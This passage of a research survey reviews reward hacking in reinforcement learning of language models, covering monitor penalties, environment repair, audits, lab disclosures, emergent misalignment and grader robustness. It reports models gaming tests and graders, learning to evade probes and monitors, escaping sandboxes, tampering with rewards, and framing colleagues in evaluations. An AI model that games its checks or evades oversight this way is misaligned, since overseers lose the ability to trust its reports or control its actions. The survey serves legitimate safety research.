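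A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the policy no pattern to exploit.

Even when a monitor's mistakes are random, cheating can earn more than honest work on hard tasks. In this experiment, a passing program earned 3.5 points, one that merely compiled earned 0.5, and an alarm subtracted 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 3.5 when missed and 0.5 when caught, or 0.8 on average. A model that honestly solves 35% of the problems earns more, about 1.25 per attempt after false alarms. The two are equal at a solve rate of 20%, roughly where the model started, and cheating earns more on tasks with a lower solve rate.

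Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. Stronger ones suppressed more of it, but they also made the monitor a larger part of what the policy was optimising. With the heaviest penalty, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of the runs degenerated into returning only wrong answers. Dropping attempts flagged by the probe stopped the policy from shifting its representations to evade it, but some runs still learned cheats that the probe had never recognised. Dropping attempts flagged by the judge didn't help.

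A stronger judge, a lower threshold for alarms and easier problems all helped, and in two other environments some combinations reduced hacking to its level before training. The researchers still conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design". An earlier workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented training-time interventions more favourably.

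These results seem to conflict with the success of the code-only penalty in the Tencent study. One likely reason is that the Tencent monitor read code without comments or explanations, which were the parts of the answer that misled Wong and colleagues' judges. Evidence from execution is even harder to explain away. But each Tencent penalty was tested in one run of 160 steps, while Wong and colleagues trained for 400, so a longer run might have exposed blind spots in those detectors too.

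### Repair after the policy has learned to cheat

One run in the Tencent study started from a policy that had already learned to cheat. The researchers took a checkpoint from the run with the reasoning monitor, when 88.3% of attempts on the training tasks were hacks, and trained it for 80 more steps with online repair.

Hacking on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps. On the held-out tasks, which nobody had repaired, the policy still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts after all 80 steps, barely below the 86.9% at the end of the original penalty run. It solved tasks honestly in 10.3% of attempts, about half the rate of the policy trained with repair from the start. On the tasks with unfamiliar loopholes, it cheated 24.2% of the time.

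Two updates can hardly have changed the policy's tendency to cheat. The training figure fell sharply because it counts only cheats that pass, and the patched environments stopped them from passing. A laboratory that looked only at its repaired environments would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The small effect of the rest of the 80 steps is more surprising. GRPO's arithmetic may explain it, though the researchers did not test this. In a repaired environment, a failed cheat and an honest failure both earn zero. The cheat therefore gets a negative advantage, and becomes less likely, only if an honest attempt in the same group passes. Otherwise every advantage is zero and nothing discourages the cheat. When nearly nine in ten attempts are cheats, a group of 16 contains only about two honest ones, and on a hard task both will usually fail.

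In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation. They assume that a laboratory has a strict test that takes too many resources to run on every attempt, and they ask which attempts to check and what reward to give an attempt caught cheating. Their main experiment used the same replaceable test function as Wong and colleagues and started from a policy that already cheated in 24% of its attempts.

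The obvious choice is to score a caught cheat as a failure. When the researchers checked every passing attempt and did this, 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of attempts were still hacks at the end of three runs. They also tried a reward as far below failure as a pass lies above it:

reward for a caught cheat = 2 × (reward for failing) − (reward for passing)

A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a caught cheat earns −1. In the eight-attempt example, this changes the cheat's advantage from +2.65 to −2.65 and gives each honest failure +0.38 instead of −0.38. The policy learns to avoid the cheat even when no attempt solves the task honestly. With this penalty and a check on every pass, hacking disappeared in all three runs.

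Checking every pass and scoring the cheats as failures gives the policy the same rewards as a perfect repair of every environment would. The results of that condition were uneven, which suggests that repair alone does not reliably stop cheating once it is established. The late-rescue run is consistent with this.

Li and colleagues looked for the best way to choose which passing attempts to check when the budget doesn't cover all of them. They check the groups with the fewest passes first, because a missed cheat has the largest advantage there. When the budget covered a third of passing attempts, this order brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. The hacking rate on held-out problems fell from 14.9% to between 0.1% and 0.3%. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left 36% to 52% of attempts as hacks. Checking the groups with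 the fewest passes first also failed when the budget covered only a tenth of passing attempts.

By the end of the random-order runs, between 84% and 95% of the answers contained the model's own test function, including many that solved the problem correctly. A count of successful hacks can therefore miss much of this behaviour.

The drop to 0.3% is not directly comparable with the Tencent policy's 85.7%, because Li and colleagues started with much less cheating, used different tasks and had only one kind of hole to deal with. Their runs lasted 40 steps with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and they did not test whether hacking returns later. They assume that the strict test is always right. If it were sometimes wrong, an honest solution could earn less than a failed attempt, so a large penalty needs a much more reliable detector than a repair with gates does. When Lu and colleagues used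 the audits from the start of training, with access to their hidden auditor, hacking averaged 0.17% and Pass@8 was 40.0%. Neither study tried to remove an established hacking habit by both closing the holes and scoring recognised cheats below honest failures.

### Predicting when cheating will start

Repair works much better early, so it helps to know how soon cheating takes over. In the Tencent run without defences, hacking began to rise sharply around step 72. Patches that took effect 20 or 50 steps late still prevented this rise.

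*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that predicts the first step at which at least half of attempts will be hacks. For each training task, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from those probabilities, then updates the probabilities for every task, because a rewarded cheat on one task can make cheating more likely on others. The researchers fit the update rules to recordings of real training runs.

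The simulator used data from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training plans. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%, because onset varied considerably between repeated runs. The simulator also ranked the plans fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.85.

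The initial rate of cheating did not determine the onset, and some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. Making more attempts per task brought the onset forward, probably because the policy had more chances to find the cheat. Putting easy tasks first also brought it forward. That order leaves the hard tasks for the end, where fewer honest successes compete with a cheat that the policy may already have found. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' finding that an easier set of problems reduced the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%, because reordering the tasks doesn't change the difficulty of the set.

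Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four task orders and then trained with them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and honest accuracy before that point was slightly higher. The delay gives a laboratory more time to train or to repair environments, but it does not remove any loopholes. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of tasks, with the hacks already labelled. The study covered two known loopholes, and the method cannot predict a kind of cheat absent from the recorded runs.

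## What laboratories found in their own environments, and what the flaws taught their models

Deng and colleagues' simulator, like most experiments on reward hacking during training, deals with loopholes the researchers already knew about. A laboratory with hundreds of thousands of environments has no complete list of their flaws. In 2026, Anthropic, Xiaomi and OpenAI disclosed some of the flaws they had found in their own environments.

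### A month-long freeze at Anthropic

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, a month after the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations.

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and has since been building tools to catch bad habits that models learn in reinforcement learning. By spring 2026, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training runs. But a person had to rule on each flagged environment, and the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them.

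Some faults had already affected training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, and the model had begun addressing code comments to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned none. It was also earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits and changed the environments to prevent their return. Neither habit requires access to the grader or a leaked answer, so isolation would not have prevented them. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also seems wiser than repairing the environments and continuing, because repairs barely reduced cheating on other tasks in Lu and colleagues' late-rescue run.

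Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's visible reasoning in a fraction of its runs, because of misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments. It tries hard to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide how it actually reasons.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software and introduced a specification that every reward and environment must now follow, while the owners of individual environments tested and fixed them. The company flagged more than a tenth of the environments then in use for production training, some because they allowed reward hacking and others because they had broken tasks or the wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a rebuilt review before it could return to training. Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged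 environments were hackable or how many it abandoned.

The 10% is hard to compare with the 16% to 22% of public terminal tasks on which attacking models cheated, because Anthropic counted more kinds of fault but only those it noticed. It also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and that other flaws went undetected. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

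After the security incidents in the summer, Anthropic separately paused the training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It also added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox, and designed it to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection, a danger illustrated by Wong and colleagues' experiments. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review and others needed an updated classifier.

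In a follow-up assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic repeats a warning from the August post that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. This fits the attack-and-repair experiments, in which stronger attackers found holes that weaker ones had missed. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

The two posts differ somewhat on the effects of the flawed environments. In August, Anthropic suspected that flaws it had failed to eliminate were partly to blame for the incidents. In the follow-up, it looked for the origin of one failing, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Anthropic found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it found no single root cause. The other failing, recklessness,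 is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is closer to what one would expect a model to learn from environments that reward success however it is achieved.

METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. The investigation covers what the models did in those evaluations, so the figures on training environments are still Anthropic's own.

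### What Xiaomi's attacker missed

*MiMo-V2.6* gives more technical detail about how Xiaomi cleaned its environments. The main problem in software-repair tasks was that agents found the published fix. They obtained newer releases of the package they were supposed to repair, fetched its current source code, or read the public discussion of the bug.

Some leaks came from how the environments were built. Engineers have to apply the reference solution to confirm that the tests work, and this can leave traces of it in logs, compiled files and caches. Xiaomi removes these traces, including caches outside the project's folder, but keeps the external packages that an agent needs to rebuild the project offline. It also blocks network access to published fixes and deletes later Git history but keeps the earlier history.

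The engineers also check the tests. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent examines all four attempts together with the tests and the reference solution. This auditor first sets out what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. The comparison can reveal tests that are too loose or too strict.

After this cleaning, Xiaomi's attacking agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment, but the final training run still contained hacks. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both model sizes. Each training step included 25,088 attempts (16 at each of 1,568 tasks), so if the share refers to the whole batch, up to about 500 attempts per step could have been hacks. The engineers expected some hacks because a policy that keeps changing may discover shortcuts that the attacker missed.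 They audited the policy's attempts throughout training and used the findings to clean the environments further.

For most coding tasks, a grading model also examines each group of attempts during training. When it confirms that a solution depends on a leaked answer, the reward becomes zero and the training system recalculates the group's advantages. Xiaomi uses a version of the GRPO formula without the division by the standard deviation:

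A = r − mean of the group's rewards

Suppose four of eight attempts pass and one of the four copied a leaked fix. Without the correction, all four receive +0.5. With it, the mean reward falls to 0.375, the three honest solutions receive +0.625 each, and the copied one receives −0.375. If the copied solution is the only one that passes, the group provides no training signal, as with any penalty of this kind.

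The grader also ranks the remaining solutions by quality. It gives each a factor f of at most 1, and the system rescales the results so that the total positive advantage stays the same:

A′ = λfA, where λ = ΣA / ΣfA

The sums run over the passing solutions. If two of the three honest solutions are good (f = 1) and the third is clumsy (f = 0.5), λ is 1.2. The good solutions get +0.75 each and the clumsy one +0.375. (Xiaomi caps λ in practice, so that a few good solutions cannot receive an extreme boost.)

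This ranking deals with behaviour that is hard to classify as cheating. Policies trained without the grader increasingly added speculative fallback code, suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings in ways specific to the evaluation. These habits can help a patch pass hidden tests, but they make the code worse. Fixing the verifier would do little to stop them, because the resulting programs may pass every test legitimately. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

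Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model, of which 12.7%, or about $330,000, went to grading of all kinds, including the search for hacks. The results are self-reported, but Xiaomi has released a selection of its environments and its training logs, so outsiders can try to hack some of the environments.

### OpenAI's guidelines and a grading mistake

OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's first defence is to avoid rewarding hacks. Agents and people clean the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which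 training stops.

The guidelines are part of an attempt to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those fields. As reported, the guidelines recommend practices but include no measurements of how well they work.

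OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training systems. These measures also block one of the most common ways for models to find published answers.

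OpenAI has disclosed that it broke its own rule against showing graders a model's reasoning. Some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, had graded that reasoning. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors can read the models' intentions from their reasoning, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The conclusion therefore has more support than a laboratory's unreviewed account of its own environments.

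Anthropic and OpenAI both had a firm policy against rewarding visible reasoning, and each independently violated it because an environment did not behave as its builders intended. Neither a stronger test suite nor an attacking agent that looks for ways to earn reward would necessarily reveal such a fault.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may start to misbehave elsewhere too. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad harmful behaviour, and they first observed it in models fine-tuned on insecure code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked whether ordinary reward hacking has the same effect.

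Researchers told a model about three ways of cheating, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them, such as invented news articles. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect, which suggests that rewarding the cheats caused it.

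Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments, so they could not repeat this experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK government's AI Security Institute with open models and public programming problems, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

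The researchers got more consistent hacking after switching to problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. This would be expected from the arithmetic of GRPO, although they also changed other parts of the setup. In the prompted runs, the instructions described the three cheats and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them at most of the training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

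The misbehaviour that followed was uneven. For some of the worst runs, the table shows the percentage of responses that a strict judging model classified as misaligned.

| Model and source of its knowledge | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
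| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

Most of the effect appears in the last two columns, where a model can disrupt the system that monitors it or frame a colleague for something. General conversation reveals little. (The overall scores that the researchers publish equal the sum of these four rates divided by six, as if two tests that they had dropped each scored zero. The separate rates are therefore more informative.)

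Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way, except that the cheats did not work, so comparing the two groups roughly shows what hardening prevents. In the prompted runs, most models that had learned to hack did worse than their counterparts on the tests about monitors and colleagues, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly differed. In the runs with documents, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned overall than its counterpart. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because the comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment. Removing the opportunity to cheat prevented some misbehaviour, but the amount depended heavily on the model.

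The replication also differs from Anthropic's result in that the synthetic documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. Some of the effect in the documents setting may therefore come from training on text about reward hacking. The comparison models also help control for this because they were trained on the same documents.

The researchers suggest that the effect may be weaker because three simple cheats are easy to memorise, so the models had no need to develop a general habit of seeking reward. Smaller open models may also associate cheating less strongly with being bad, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one doing it. These models may also be hard to corrupt, since Olmo 32B's overall score rose by only about 4 points when the team fine-tuned it on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment.

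The problem was also difficult to detect. Many training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. With a stronger penalty, Olmo models still learned to cheat, but their visible reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Telling one misaligned model that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave ethically did. Golechha and colleagues treat both observations as preliminary because they come from only a few runs.

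OpenAI researchers had seen similarly limited effects a year earlier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of hacking. Both scored 0% on the study's main misalignment evaluation. The researchers then looked for subtler changes by measuring deception on three data sets, and concluded that reward hacking causes "some misaligned behaviors", which the main evaluation had not detected.

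### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

The planted cheats in these studies are simpler and less varied than the flaws in a production training set. To see what a model learns from real flaws, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own environments. It chose environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or that its reviewers had found hackable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even through potentially harmful actions. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, including some that supposedly belonged to outsiders. It would tamper with its own reward and give dangerous advice when a grader would reward it, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Two of the scenarios drew on real incidents, including the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. A language model simulated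 the results of every action, so the actions had no real effects.

The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and misbehaving offered no prospect of a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current task. They warn that ordinary behavioural evaluations give little sign that anything is wrong with the model.

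Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research use the term *reward-seeking* for a similar pattern, in which a model forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. Their definition applies whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training checkpoints of several frontier models already reason explicitly about graders without special prompting. A model that does this will not necessarily cheat, since a person taking an exam also thinks about the examiner. But its score in a well-guarded environment is a poor indication of what it would do with a weaker grader.

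The model's narrow motive may also explain why general questions revealed so little in the British and OpenAI studies, since answering a question about its goals earns a model no points. But it doesn't explain why the Olmo models framed a colleague, which also brought them no obvious reward.

Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model from before this training and on several publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. These comparisons don't establish how much of the change the flawed environments caused. The earlier version had also had less reinforcement learning of any kind, so that comparison alone cannot separate the effect of hacking from the effect of further training. The public models help because they had gone through production training with most of the flawed environments filtered out or repaired, but they differ from the test model in many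 other ways. A cleaner test would be to train a second copy for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, much as Golechha and colleagues did with their planted cheats.

The share of hackable environments was also far higher than in normal training. All 80 were hackable, whereas Anthropic's April review flagged over a tenth of its production mix for faults of all kinds. The experiment shows what large amounts of rewarded hacking can do to a capable model, but not how much a laboratory can leave in place without harm. Lu and colleagues saw no spread of hacking when a quarter of their environments stayed exploitable, although their model was much smaller and their run much shorter. In *Countdown-Code*, however, a tiny share of cheating examples was enough to start the habit. A safe threshold, if there is one, probably depends on how often the policy finds the remaining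 exploits and how much each one increases its reward.

Anthropic believes its spring clean-up is a major reason its production models are unlikely to engage in more dangerous reward-seeking. The 80-environment experiment makes this plausible, but the company did not train a production model without the clean-up for comparison. It also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, or even of the problems in its own incidents.

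### Changing what the model learns from a hole

If developers can't find every flaw in an environment, they can try to limit the damage from those that remain. One method is inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, then leave out that permission when they deploy the model.

The method may change how the model generalises from a rewarded cheat, but it does not change the reward. In the eight-attempt example, the cheat gets the same large advantage whatever the prompt says. For a task x with instructions p, the update still raises π(cheat | x, p), the probability of the cheat given both. If the instructions ask for a real solution, the cheat is a small act of disobedience, and a model that becomes more willing to disobey will produce it more often. If the instructions permit exploits, the model can produce the same cheat while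 following them.

Golechha and colleagues offer a rough theory of emergent misalignment that would explain why this could help. They think the model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Permission to cheat removes the first step, because the behaviour no longer counts as bad. On this theory, hardening prevents emergent misalignment by stopping the cheat from earning reward, while inoculation prevents it by stopping the rewarded cheat from affecting the model's character.

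The evidence that inoculation prompting helps is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a clear benefit in Anthropic's setup. The British team trained Olmo 7B six times, each time with a different instruction. Some instructions encouraged or allowed hacking, while others forbade it, called it misaligned or left the matter open. The runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues, the opposite of the intended effect. However, the team ran each instruction only once, and all six runs used the stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, a setting in which the researchers later came to expect less misalignment anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence against inoculation prompting, but it gives a laboratory little reason to assume that the benefit will carry over to its own models.

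Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six instructions, and it learned fastest when told to cheat. Inoculation gives a policy permission to exploit a task, so the policy tries exploits more often. On a hard task, those rewarded exploits replace honest practice. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, undefended training produced about half the honest performance of online repair, and inoculation would not prevent that kind of loss. A laboratory that trains models to write better software therefore has a commercial reason to fix the flaws in its environments even if inoculation removes every moral side effect.

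A more speculative worry is that a model trained with inoculation prompting learns that exploits are fine when somebody has allowed them, and so could become too ready to assume it has permission. Anthropic describes a failure of this general kind in Claude Mythos 5, which kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Nobody has linked that behaviour to inoculation prompting, but it shows how much can depend on whether a model correctly judges what it is allowed to do.

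The researchers who trained the model on 80 flawed environments recommend that developers combine the method with hardening. They want laboratories to attack their own environments, monitor transcripts during training, and use techniques such as inoculation for the hacks that remain.

Xiaomi's engineers tried to make the model less inclined to cheat before reinforcement learning began. They collected cases in which an early model had cheated, then had the model reflect on the faulty reasoning, revise it and continue honestly. They added the corrected examples, in which the original mistake was still recognisable, to an intermediate stage of training. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no separate measurement of the effect.

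Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes environments designed to teach good behaviour. Anthropic found that these can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking, and the follow-up assessment reports that adding more of them reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. These environments also need rewards, which a model can game. Mythos Preview, for example, piled on disclaimers to collect an honesty reward in what was effectively one of these environments.

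## Reward signals meant to be robust by design

No program can check whether a disclaimer is honest, a report is useful or a page is well laid out, so laboratories that train for such qualities usually use another model to supply the reward. For these cases, the 2021 agenda called for learned reward functions that withstand optimisation. Researchers have kept looking for such rewards so that they don't have to patch every task. Some train graders against attacks, others limit how far the policy may move from behaviour they trust, and others use proof checkers that cannot accept an invalid argument.

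### Training graders to resist attack

The simplest model grader reads a task and an answer and returns yes or no. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that this verdict is noisy for complex requests, because an answer can meet some requirements and miss others. In its alternative, one model derives a checklist of separate criteria from the instruction, a grader judges each one, and the answer receives partial credit.

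*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that model graders tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Even answers containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase passed 80.6% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B as the grader, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with o1.

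Policies find these weaknesses during training. In one study in the survey, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same opening phrase. In another, with a yes-or-no grader, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The behavior became entrenched within about 170 steps.

The second study also tried the remedy proposed in 2021. The researchers searched for short strings of text that flip the grader's verdict, then fine-tuned the grader to reject answers containing them. In training against the hardened grader, the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen earlier on two data sets recurred. But when the researchers repeated the search against the hardened graders, they found new strings that produced wrong acceptances 8.75% to 31% of the time.

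This is one of the best results so far for attack-trained graders. As with hardened test suites, the known attacks stop working and a new search finds more, but training goes much better in the meantime. The result offers no guarantee beyond the attacks tested, and it rests on one pairing of policy and grader. A different method, which trains a grader on cut-off answers labelled as wrong, reduced acceptance of the stock phrases to 0.1%, but nobody had tested it during reinforcement learning. That test matters because one grader of individual reasoning steps withstood attacks that used its own gradients, yet a policy in training still learned to exploit it.

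A fixed grader can also become less accurate when the answers it grades change. In one experiment outside reinforcement learning, a grader without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests, since nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their votes counted for about two independent ones.

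A reward signal that resists attack would be most valuable where no test can be written, but the written criteria used there can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on medical questions against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not really meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, the share did not grow, but the criteria themselves were still faulty. When other models compared the answers without the list, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts.

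Graders that reason before they decide can seem harder to exploit than they are. In another study in the survey, policies trained against such graders learned to write answers that fooled both the graders and the stronger model used to measure true quality.

### Errors that a policy can learn to use

An imperfect grader need not ruin training. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, purely at random. Correct answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is what training can learn from:

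J = 1 − a − b

For the MATH-500 grader above, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. If its errors were random, training would still favour correct answers, with about half the usual signal. At J = 0 the policy would learn nothing, and below zero it would learn to give wrong answers. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

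Errors that depend on something the policy can control are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic tasks and found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome well. Gupta and Joshi report that honest success was 85.6% with a correct verifier, fell to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain common word, and stalled at 64.3% with a different trigger. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage because it gave wrong answers too small an advantage. The drop in honest success roughly followed that advantage multiplied by how often the policy initially used the trigger.

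These results suggest that some loose tests are less urgent to fix than others. In another study in the survey, incomplete tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by more than 8 points. Accuracy on new problems did not fall, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently found no general way to write wrong programs that passed. An agent that can reach the grader or look up answers can pass many tests without solving the problems, so isolation deserves priority over tightening every test.

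There is little evidence on how well these defences work. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors in reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No study in their survey showed that one method handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A proxy usually works well for ordinary behaviour and fails for behaviour that its designers never considered. One response is to leave the proxy alone and keep the policy close to ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a definition and a guarantee. (A perfect proxy is too much to ask for, since an earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues, as they summarise it, shows that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling.)

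Their definition starts from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition applies to a whole policy, whereas Lu and colleagues count individual attempts. A policy that cheats on some tasks but improves enough on others would not count as reward hacking.

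The guarantee also needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved. For each action in each situation, divide the new policy's frequency by the base policy's. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of that ratio under the new policy, minus 1. If the gain in each reward is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, and a policy at distance χ² from the base policy can raise that average by at most √χ². So r times the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus the remainder's largest possible contribution, and dividing by r gives the bound.

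With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the right-hand side is positive when 0.19 × χ² is below 1, which means a χ² divergence below about 5.3. For a pass-or-fail reward and a base policy that passes half the time, a gain of 1 means passing every time. If the new policy achieves this by eliminating the base policy's failures and keeping the same mix of passing attempts, χ² is 1 and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63.

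Reinforcement learning often changes a policy more drastically. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 attempts and training raises that to half of all attempts. The behaviour becomes 5,000 times as likely, so χ² is about 2,500. At r = 0.9, the policy would need a proxy gain of about 22 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. A policy that starts out passing 6% of the time can gain at most about 4 standard deviations.

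The bound cannot distinguish a rare exploit from a rare correct method when training makes either one common. For example, a base policy might solve a hard task honestly in 6% of attempts and use an exploit in 0.01%. Passing and being correct then have a correlation of about 0.999, so the tests look almost perfect. If training raises the exploit to half of all attempts and scales everything else down proportionally, the pass rate rises from about 6% to 53%, while true success falls from 6% to 3%. If training instead raises a rare but correct method from 0.01% to half, the pass rate and χ² are the same, but true success is 53%. The bound depends only on those quantities and r, so it is the same in both cases and cannot certify either trained policy.

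In practice, developers more often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Raising a behaviour's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 gives a KL divergence of only about 3.9. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for χ² because it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. They compare how often the policies reach each situation as well as how they choose within it, because a small change in choices can lead an agent to quite different situations after many steps.

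They tested the idea in simulators and on chatbot answers. In the traffic simulator, the proxy rewarded average speed, and the unconstrained policy learned to make cars block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flowed freely. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for four of the five settings.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, χ² limit | Trained on true reward |
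|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
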